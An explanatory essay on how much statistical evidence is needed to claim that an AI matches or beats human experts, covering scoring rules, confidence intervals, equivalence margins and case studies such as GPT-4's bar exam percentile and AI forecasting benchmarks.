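# How much evidence it takes to claim that an AI outperforms human experts

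## What is compared when AI is tested against experts

Studies that compare AI with human experts give both the same kind of task, score the answers and report which did better. Two such results made news in the autumn of 2026. In medicine, Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's AI tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In forecasting, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems had caught up with or overtaken the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

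To check a claim that an AI outperforms experts, a reader needs to know five things: which AI system took the test, which experts it was compared with, which questions they answered, which score was used to compare them, and which wider population of experts and questions the claim is meant to cover. Changing any one of these can change whether the AI wins.

### The system, the experts and the questions

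"The AI" in a headline is often a specialised system rather than an ordinary chatbot. Microsoft's tool simulates a panel of clinicians. The AI forecasters Alexander has in mind come mostly from start-ups, which surround a language model with software that organises its work; he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of these systems, from Cassi AI. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent material, and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then analyses the reasoning and produces the final probability. A good score is evidence about the whole system, and any one of its models might do worse alone.

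The expert baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of human experts, against which researchers compare the AI. Its level depends on who the experts are and how researchers combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the median forecast of its superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. A median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it, because their individual errors partly cancel. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at planning AI experiments, instead uses the best human attempt at each task. At least two of its 24 recruits attempted each task, and all had research experience related to their tasks. An AI could outperform the typical expert in a field and still fall short of either baseline.

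Experts' scores also depend on their working conditions. They will score higher with an hour and a library than with five minutes and no books, yet many publications leave such details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and any important difference between the human test and the AI's.

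Alexander's claim is limited to "traditional" forecasting questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. A conditional question asks instead how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his post, they did significantly worse. Traditional questions also vary in how hard they are for a machine. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices and takes others from prediction platforms. The institute regards the platform questions as the better test of human-like judgement, because they often concern one-off events with no long run of data.

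### Accuracy, the Brier score and the peer score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a person or system answers correctly. It suits a diagnosis or a multiple-choice law exam, provided that somebody can establish the right answer. It is a poor measure of forecasts because it ignores how likely the forecaster thought the event was. A forecaster who gives an event a 51% chance and one who gives it 99% both count as right if the event happens and wrong if it does not.

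The Brier score takes the stated probability into account. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 0.8:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The forecast may have been sound despite its score of 0.64, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Over many such events, a forecaster who says 0.8 and is right about the odds will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecaster who rounds the same events up to certainty scores 0 four times in five and 1 the rest of the time, for a worse average of 0.20. Statisticians call this scoring rule "proper" because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

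Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in an earlier round of ForecastBench. The benchmark has since moved to an index on which higher is better. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains that an infallible forecaster gets 100, someone who always answers 50% gets 50, and the typical superforecaster gets 68.9, which is what a person would earn by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all then happened. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

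A Brier score alone is a poor measure of skill because it depends heavily on the questions. Anyone can score close to zero, the best possible score, by predicting that Scotland will not declare independence this month. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore ranks people by a peer score, which compares forecasters on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better for both scores.

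Suppose an AI gives an event a probability of 0.8 while two people give it 0.7 and 0.6. The event happens. The three log scores are −0.22, −0.36 and −0.51, and the peer scores come to about +21 for the AI, +1 for the first person and −22 for the second. They sum to zero, as peer scores always do on any one question. Had the event not happened, the AI would have scored about −55, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. (Metaculus also averages each score over the time a question stays open, which this example ignores.)

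A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so comparing forecasters on the same question largely removes the effect of difficulty. But a peer score is meaningful only relative to the other forecasters, so a score of +21 against amateurs is not equivalent to +21 against professionals.

### From 100 questions to all such questions

An AI's results on a set of test cases matter mainly as evidence of how it would do on similar cases, since no doctor will see exactly the same patients again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the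 broader universe of similar questions. The experts are also a sample, since ten forecasters or twenty doctors are used to represent a whole profession.

In a hypothetical test, an AI and a panel of experts answer the same 100 questions, with the panel agreeing on one answer to each. The AI gets 80 right and the panel gets 74. Those 100 questions are a sample, and another 100 of the same kind might have produced 77 for the AI and 78 for the panel.

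The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For the AI, that is √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points. For the experts, it is 4.4 points. A score's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, from 72.2% to 87.8% for the AI and from 65.4% to 82.6% for the experts.

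The claim, though, is about the difference between the two scores. The standard error of that difference combines the standard errors of the scores: √(4.0² + 4.4²) = 5.9 points. The AI's lead is therefore 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to +17.6, so the results are compatible with an AI that is far better than the experts or somewhat worse. If researchers repeated the whole test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference.

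This calculation treats the two scores as independent. When both sides answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a narrower interval. The calculation also accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, and a different panel of experts might have scored higher or lower than 74.

A significance test uses the same numbers but starts from a null hypothesis, here that the AI and the experts are equally accurate across the whole population of questions. The p-value is how often chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. A lead of 6 points is 1.01 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.31. If there were no real difference, roughly three tests in ten would still show a gap of 6 points or more. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, and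 this p-value is far above that threshold.

The p-value of 0.31 is calculated by assuming that the AI and the experts are equally good, so it cannot give the probability that they are. It does not mean that there is a 31% chance that they are equally good, or a 69% chance that the AI is better. Even *Biostatistics*, a tutorial for clinicians, wrongly describes the p-value as the chance that a researcher is wrong in declaring a difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people read these statistics, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

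Suppose that researchers test 1,000 AI systems against experts, that 900 of the systems are exactly as good as the experts, and that the tests detect half of the 100 real differences. At the 0.05 threshold, the tests will find those 50 real differences and about 45 false ones that are due to chance. Nearly half of the significant results are therefore false, even though each has a p-value below 0.05.

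A small p-value also doesn't mean a large difference. On a test of 10,000 questions, a lead of 80% to 78.5% gives a p-value of about 0.009, but a lead that small may not matter to any patient or client. A large p-value doesn't establish that two sides are equal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the narrow lead of Metaculus's professional forecasters over a team of bots, so luck could easily explain that lead. The p-value doesn't show how large a true difference the contest could have missed. In the invented test, the interval from −5.6 to +17.6 is far more informative than the p-value.

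### Chance, bias and unrepresentative tests

The last few paragraphs are about chance. The AI may lead by 6 points because the test happened to include questions that favored it. Adding questions reduces this risk, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

Adding more questions does not correct a biased comparison, in which something other than skill favours one side. Suppose the AI in the invented test could search the medical literature and the experts could not, and that this accounts for its whole lead. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would shrink to between 4.8 and 7.2 points and the p-value would fall far below one in a million, but it would still be wrong to say that the AI knows more medicine than the experts. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) describes a software library for these calculations and acknowledges that it cannot correct for inconsistent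 test procedures behind the numbers that users enter. ForecastBench may be biased in this way. Harford points out that its superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while current AI systems answer another. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time.

A large and fair comparison can also use questions that do not resemble the work. Diagnosing a tidy written case with one correct answer is a different task from diagnosing a patient who forgets to mention the important symptom. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that Princeton researchers sent to the standards institute, points to a growing number of field reports of a gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform in use. A confidence interval does not account for this gap, because it extends a result only to questions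 like those in the test. Estimating how well an AI would diagnose patients in consultations therefore requires a test with cases from consultations.

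## Better, no worse, or not shown to differ

The invented test of 100 questions didn't show that the AI was better than the experts. It also didn't show that the AI was as good as the experts, though people often read such results that way. Showing that an AI is as good as experts requires a separate test. Medicines regulators have rules for such tests because they often have to compare a new drug with an existing drug instead of a placebo.

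The test needs a margin, the largest difference that would still count as unimportant. Let d be the true difference in accuracy (AI minus experts, in percentage points) across the whole population of questions, and let M be the margin. Researchers can then make three claims, each with a null hypothesis that the data must rule out:

- Superiority means that the AI is better. The null hypothesis is d ≤ 0, and the whole confidence interval must lie above zero.
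- Non-inferiority means that the AI is not worse by more than the margin. The null hypothesis is d ≤ −M, and the whole interval must lie above −M.
- Equivalence means that the two differ by less than the margin. The null hypothesis is that d ≤ −M or d ≥ M, and the whole interval must lie between −M and M.

To claim parity is to claim that the AI and the experts differ by no more than a margin stated in advance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies all three rules to a 95% confidence interval, which limits the chance of each false claim to 2.5%.

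### Four results with a margin of 2 points

| 95% interval for the AI's lead | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | Yes | Yes | No | The AI is better |
| (−1, 5) | No | Yes | No | The AI is at most 1 point worse and may be better |
| (−1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes | The AI and the experts are at parity |
| (−8, 9) | No | No | No | None of the three claims |

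Only the interval (−1, 1) rules out an important difference in both directions. The first interval fails the test of equivalence because the AI may be as much as 5 points better, which doesn't count against the AI. The second interval also allows for the AI being that much better.

The last two intervals have almost the same midpoint, 0 and 0.5, and neither result is statistically significant, so a press release could describe both as "no significant difference". But (−8, 9) is compatible with an AI that is 8 points worse than the experts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI decision models that also uses a 2-point margin, classifies such results separately as "no difference detected" and never counts them as equivalence.

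An AI can also be both non-inferior and worse. With an interval of (−1.5, −0.5), the AI is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case like this among its example results.

Researchers usually test for equivalence with two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the data rule out d ≤ −M, and the other tests whether they rule out d ≥ M. Researchers claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains.

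The interval (−1, 5) has a midpoint of 2 and a standard error of 1.53 points, which is its width of 6 divided by 2 × 1.96. The midpoint is 4 points, or 2.6 standard errors, above −2, so the first test gives a p-value of 0.004. It is exactly +2, so the second test gives 0.5, and the claim of equivalence fails. For (−1, 1), both p-values are about 0.00004.

Many researchers run each test at the 5% level. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out that this is the same as checking whether a 90% interval fits inside the margin. The EMA's 95% interval is stricter because it corresponds to running each test at the 2.5% level.

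### "No significant difference, therefore equal"

The argument from a non-significant result to parity runs like this:

1. The study found no statistically significant difference between the AI and the experts.
2. If they differed by an amount that matters, the study would have found a significant difference.
3. Therefore they do not differ by an amount that matters.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but authors usually state only the first. The second is a claim about the study's power, and it is normally false in a small study. In the test of 100 questions, only a gap of about 11.6 points or more would have been significant. If the AI had truly been 5 points worse than the experts, the test would have had about a 13% chance of detecting it.

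Treating "no significant difference" as parity makes parity easier to claim after a small study. Suppose an AI is 10 points worse than the experts. With 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and a significance test will almost never miss the gap. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 6 points, and the test will miss the gap about six times in ten. With 25 questions, it will miss the gap almost nine times in ten. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" is therefore more likely to succeed by using fewer questions. Requiring an equivalence test removes that advantage, because the confidence interval from 25 questions is about 47 points wide and cannot fit between −2 and +2.

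In an early forecasting study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared the combined forecasts of twelve language models with those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Their main analysis found that the models were "not statistically different" from the crowd, and they concluded that language models can rival human crowds. They also tested for equivalence, which many authors don't, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. Their margin was a "medium" effect size, by convention about half a standard deviation, and nobody had judged that a loss of accuracy that large would be unimportant.

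### The AIA Forecaster

A larger study from November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues), used the same reasoning to conclude that language models can match or exceed expert human forecasters. The system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has ten agents that search the news independently and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A statistical correction pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5.

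The experts were 39 superforecasters from *ForecastBench* (2024), who together had answered 200 questions. Each median was taken over about eight forecasts. Many questions required forecasts for several dates, so there were 498 items to score. Alur and colleagues ran their system on these questions as a backtest, which risks leakage, and then on an updated set of 602 items. They also compared it with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. The scores below are Brier scores, so lower is better.

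| Test | Items | AI | Comparison | p-value | Authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, first set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 | 0.152 | Indistinguishable |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 | 0.095 | Indistinguishable |
| Past prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.057 | The AI trails |
| Live prediction markets | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 | None given | Too few to tell |

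The headline figures of 0.108 and 0.111 come from the first set alone. The updated set is probably not an independent confirmation, because the outcomes in both sets start on the same day in July 2024 and the sets seem to share many questions.

Alur and colleagues describe their result in the abstract as "performance equal to human superforecasters". Elsewhere they prefer "statistically indistinguishable", which the Forecasting Research Institute also used when it announced likely parity in 2026. In both cases, the finding is only that the difference was not significant. Alur and colleagues state no margin, so they do not test for equivalence.

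The paper's own results show why a p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish equality. The gap between the AI and the market price isn't significant at that threshold either, so by the same reasoning the AI would have equalled the market. Yet the paper reports that the AI trails the market. This is sensible because the gap, 0.015, is more than four times the gap between the AI and the superforecasters.

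The live test avoids leakage because nobody knew the outcomes when the system made its forecasts in August 2025. The AI beat the market price by 0.011, about three times its lead over the superforecasters in the first backtest. But the authors said that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the two statistically, and they did not claim that the AI was equal to the market or better. Superforecasters took no part in the live test, so it gives little evidence about how the AI compares with them.

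The backtest contains better evidence than the argument built on it. The authors give no confidence interval for the gap, but their p-value of 0.152 implies an approximate one. If the test was two-sided, the AI's lead of 0.0034 on the first set has a 95% interval from about −0.001 to 0.008. If it was one-sided (the authors do not specify), the interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.010. So the AI is probably no more than 0.003 behind, which is small compared with the 0.034 gap between the superforecasters and the median member of the public. If the authors had announced a margin of, say, 0.005 in advance, they could have claimed non-inferiority. Equivalence would have required a margin of about 0.010.

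There are reasons to discount even this. The interval is too narrow if the authors treated forecasts of the same question at different dates as independent, which their description suggests. The result also depends on the mix of questions. On the 76 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, at 0.0740 to 0.0753, and the AI made up the difference on questions generated from data series. *ForecastBench* gives the two kinds equal weight, which would cut the AI's lead from 0.0034 to about 0.0015. And without the final statistical correction, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. (The authors tried the same correction on the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI stayed ahead.)

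### Who chooses the margin

Any AI would count as equivalent to any expert if the margin were large enough, so regulators want the margin fixed before the trial and justified in terms of what patients would lose.

In an example from the FDA, earlier trials had found that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. A newer drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. Reteplase met the margin, and the FDA approved the drug.

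The same method can set an upper limit on the margin for an AI, with a person who lacks the expertise in place of the placebo. The margin must be smaller than the experts' advantage over that person, or an amateur could pass as non-inferior to an expert. On the first ForecastBench set, half of the superforecasters' advantage over the public is about 0.017, and the AIA Forecaster would pass easily with that margin.

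Even so, 0.017 may be a poor margin. The EMA warns that setting a margin as a fraction of the existing treatment's benefit doesn't justify it unless someone has considered what losing that much would mean. If the treatment is very effective, half its benefit may be far too much to lose. Similarly, a fund that trades on forecasts might care about a loss much smaller than 0.017.

A margin is easier to judge when it is converted into consequences. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, researchers set a margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the AI, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2, which supports non-inferiority but not superiority. Human readers caught 48% of the cancers, so a loss of 5 points would have meant missing about one in ten of the cancers they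 now find. Statisticians can calculate that loss, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

The people who would bear the loss should therefore make the choice with advice from experts in the field, and the developer shouldn't make it alone. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. In another breast-screening study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the group managing the trial agreed on a 5-point margin before the work began and planned to test for superiority only if the AI first proved non-inferior.

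If the margin is wide enough, a study can find an AI non-inferior to experts even when it scored lower than they did. Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, tested software for reading prostate scans in a study funded by the software's maker. They measured the area under the curve, which shows how well scores separate patients with cancer from patients without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. The researchers had set a margin of 0.10 in advance, and the lower limit of the interval for the difference was −0.078, so the software was non-inferior by their rule. They concluded that it "matches" the radiologists. It would have failed with a margin of 0.05, and their best estimate is that it was worse than the radiologists.

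When the right answer is uncertain, researchers can base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns. Each human expert in turn serves as the reference, and the AI must agree with that expert about as well as the other experts do. Careless experts, who disagree a lot, would make the test easier to pass. To reduce this risk, the method uses the smallest of the margins that the comparisons produce.

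A smaller margin needs more questions, which is a reason to choose a larger one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* says that 2 points is the smallest margin its comparisons could show, and advises a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. The EMA is stricter, and says that if a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, researchers should say so rather than pick a margin they can achieve. Another option is to report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, and let readers compare it with their own. The EMA still says the formal conclusion should rest on a margin fixed in advance.

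A well-chosen margin does not make up for a poor test. Careless work tends to hide differences, which makes superiority harder to show but equivalence easier. If the questions are so easy that everybody gets them right, an AI, an expert and a schoolchild will all appear equivalent. One safeguard is to include a group expected to do worse. *ForecastBench* recruited 500 members of the public, whose median forecast was significantly less accurate than the superforecasters', so the benchmark can at least distinguish between those two groups.

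### Reporting a probability instead

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the AI is better than the experts by more than the margin, which is what most readers want to know. It also gives the probabilities that the AI is worse by more than the margin and that the difference is within the margin. To calculate these, researchers start with a prior, which states how likely they thought each possible difference was before the test, and update it with the data.

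For the interval (−8, 9) and a margin of 2 points, a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally likely beforehand, gives:

- a 36% chance that the AI is better by more than 2 points
- a 35% chance that the two are within 2 points of each other
- a 28% chance that the AI is worse by more than 2 points

Those numbers make it obvious that the study settled very little, which the phrase "no significant difference" does not.

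The answer depends on the prior, though. Somebody who expects AI and experts to be close might choose a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The same data then give a 73% chance that the two are within the margin, but under this prior the chance was already 68% before the test. A small study combined with such a prior can again lead people to mistake a lack of data for evidence of parity, so researchers should publish the probabilities from both before and after the test, and show what other reasonable priors would give. The choice of prior matters much less with enough data. For the interval (−1, 1), the chance of parity is above 99.9% under both priors.

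## Which experts, and who grades them

Even with a sensible margin and plenty of questions, a study can mislead if it compares the AI with the wrong people. The best-known example is GPT-4's result on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. A day later Illinois Tech, in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), presented the result as proof that AI could perform complex legal tasks as well as humans or better. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the argument over that 10% still shows how much the choice of comparison group can affect a result.

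### The bar exam claim

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points. Half of them come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essay questions and two longer written tasks, in which candidates draft something like a memo from a file of documents. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 157 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, or 297 in total. OpenAI's own figure was 298. Most states that use the exam pass anyone who scores at least 270, so GPT-4 had passed comfortably, and its main critic accepted that.

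The ranking had much weaker support. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. An early draft of the Katz paper mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified that exam as the one Illinois held in February 2019.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first examined which month's candidates GPT-4 was compared with. States hold the exam in July and February, and most February candidates failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median Illinois score converts to about 264 points in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 is at the 90th percentile on a February chart and about the 68th on a July chart.

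Repeaters also take the July exam. They make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores, so Martínez had to model it to leave repeaters out. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, double the first-timers' mean on the multiple-choice half, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. That put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-timers. Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers. The table gives GPT-4's approximate percentile in each group.

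| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile is easy to check. On Martínez's bell curve, about 30% of first-timers score below 270. Without them, the share of people below GPT-4 falls from 62% to (62 − 30)/(100 − 30), or roughly 46%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which looks like a slip.)

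The 15th percentile for written work is probably too low. Martínez calculated it after removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half. But the exam has no separate pass mark for each half, so some people become lawyers with weak essays and strong multiple-choice scores. Removing these lawyers lowered GPT-4's percentile, because it had outscored them on the essays.

The same score of 297 therefore puts GPT-4 near the top tenth of one group and slightly below the middle of another. OpenAI's claim about "test-takers" is roughly true of people who took the test in February. The claim was not about practising lawyers, though it was easy to read that way. Even the people who passed are mostly new graduates, so comparisons with these groups can't show how GPT-4 would have compared with a lawyer ten years into the job.

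Martínez also doubted the essay score. When he reran the multiple-choice questions 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% of them right, almost exactly the 75.7% in the original study. An essay score is harder to check because it depends on who does the marking. Official graders are trained, use a detailed list of points for each question, and first mark 30 practice essays so that they apply the same standards. GPT-4's answers were marked by a law professor and an attorney who had co-written the Katz paper. They worked together, knowing that GPT-4 had written the answers, and compared them with "representative good answers" from past candidates. Only the examining board knows what scores those past answers received. Martínez calculates that if the resulting mark was 9 points too high (out of 200), GPT-4's written work would rank at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates instead of the 42nd.

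Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and thought it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. This doesn't answer the objection about February. The July chart also predates the pandemic, since Illinois stopped publishing such charts in 2019, and GPT-4 is still only at the 68th percentile on that chart.

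Katz and colleagues make a better case for the essay marks. They write that they argued over each score, leaned towards severity, and sent samples to peers, who gave the same marks or higher. They concede that they could not reproduce the official process, and they published the answers so that readers could judge them. Only a very large marking error would turn GPT-4's pass into a fail, but a modest one would move its percentile a long way. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the reanalysis.

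### What "experts" can mean

Researchers who study working professionals also have to choose whether "expert" means the average professional, the median, the best, a qualified specialist, a team, or the combined answers of a crowd.

The average and the median can be far apart. Suppose ten lawyers take a test, nine get 80%, and one runs out of time and gets 20%. The average is 74% and the median is 80%. An AI that scores 77% beats the average even though nine of the ten lawyers scored higher.

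The best score depends on how many people took part. If lawyers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8, the best of five lawyers will score about 79 on average, and the best of fifty about 88. Saying that an AI beat the best lawyer in a study therefore means little unless the reader knows how many lawyers took part. Some of the top score is luck, and the winner would probably do a bit worse on a second test. Comparing the AI with the best human attempt at each task, as *TasteVal* does, sets an even higher standard, because the winner may be a different person each time and perhaps nobody is that good at everything.

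Legal expertise is specialized, and an employment lawyer is usually not an expert on trusts. An AI that answers questions from every field of law can look very strong against a panel of generalists and still lose on each question to the right specialist, whom a client with a lot at stake would hire.

Lawyers also tend to check one another's drafts, and a team can divide the work and catch mistakes before the client sees them. A test in which each lawyer works alone compares the AI with something closer to a first draft. Unlike members of a team, members of a crowd don't need to speak to each other, because a researcher collects their separate answers and combines them with a formula.

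I don't think any of these baselines is correct in general. A firm deciding whether to give research to an AI or a junior associate needs a comparison with junior associates. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may otherwise get no legal advice, so an AI much worse than the average lawyer could still help them.

### One forecaster against a crowd

The choice between a person and a crowd matters most in forecasting, where the advantage of a crowd has a simple mathematical explanation. Let N people give probabilities pᵢ for an event, let p̄ be the average of those probabilities, and let o be the outcome (1 or 0). Then:

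average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average Brier score of the members. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the averaged forecast, and the second measures how much the members disagree. The equation follows from writing pᵢ − o as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − o), squaring it, and averaging over the members, which makes the cross term zero. The second term can't be negative, so the averaged forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average.

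Suppose three people give an event 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. The averaged forecast is 0.7 and scores 0.09. The person who said 0.9 did much better than that, but the winner on one question is often not the winner on the next. (Medians have no such exact formula but usually behave in much the same way.)

How much of the members' error cancels in the average depends on how far they make the same mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance:

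σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average of eight people's answers has a little under half the error variance of one person's answer. Going from 12 people to 925 only reduces the variance from 45% of one person's to 40%, because averaging doesn't remove the error people share. Eight runs of one language model might have a correlation of 0.9, in which case averaging them would remove just 9% of the variance. These correlations are invented, but they show why a varied group tends to gain more from averaging than repeated runs of one model do.

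A single model that loses narrowly to the superforecasters' median on *ForecastBench* could therefore be better than most individual superforecasters. The reverse error is to compare an ensemble, such as the ten agents of the AIA Forecaster, with one person and credit the whole win to the AI's judgement. Some of the lead would come from averaging, which could also have helped a group of people. But the AIA Forecaster was compared with combined human forecasts, as were the models of Schoenegger and colleagues, so both sides had that benefit in each study. It would help if researchers reported both where the AI ranks among the individual experts and how it compares with their combined answer.

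### Time, pay, effort and tools

Bar candidates get 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question and may not consult books. Martínez points out that marks above the pass line bring no professional benefit, so candidates have little reason to aim for a very high score. He considers the exam effectively open-book for GPT-4, because much of the relevant law was already stored in its parameters.

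How the AI is prompted also matters. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions first with only a request to answer them, then with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among first-timers who passed, on this half of the exam. A comparison favors the AI if researchers spend weeks improving its prompt but give the human experts no practice.

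In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of legal research, the lawyers worked under much better conditions than bar candidates. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. The ban makes sense for comparing AI with lawyers who don't use it. But the test doesn't show whether AI does better than a lawyer who uses AI, which may now be the more useful question for a law firm.

An AI looks better by comparison when the experts in a study don't try hard. Experts who are paid a flat fee per answer have a reason to rush, while a bonus for correct answers encourages them to take more care. But even a well-paid lawyer has less at stake in a study than with a client who might sue.

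Sometimes the experts have the advantage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks based on the real work of well-paid professionals with strong records and an average of 14 years of experience. The tasks took an average of seven hours. The AI has to beat work by these same professionals, who presumably knew background that the written instructions leave out.

### The Vals studies of legal work

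Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has published two comparisons between AI products and lawyers. The first, from February 2025, tested products from four vendors on seven tasks, such as extracting information from documents, and drew its material from large American law firms. An outside company, Cognia Law, supplied the lawyers, and Vals AI graded the answers automatically, as Law360 reported in *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. In many cases the products did as well as the lawyers or better, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The lawyers were clearly better at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. They scored 70.1%, against 55.2% for the only product that attempted the task, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*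 (2025).

The second study, from October 2025, covered only legal research. It tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions that law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith helped write, along with model answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers they were compared with scored 69%.

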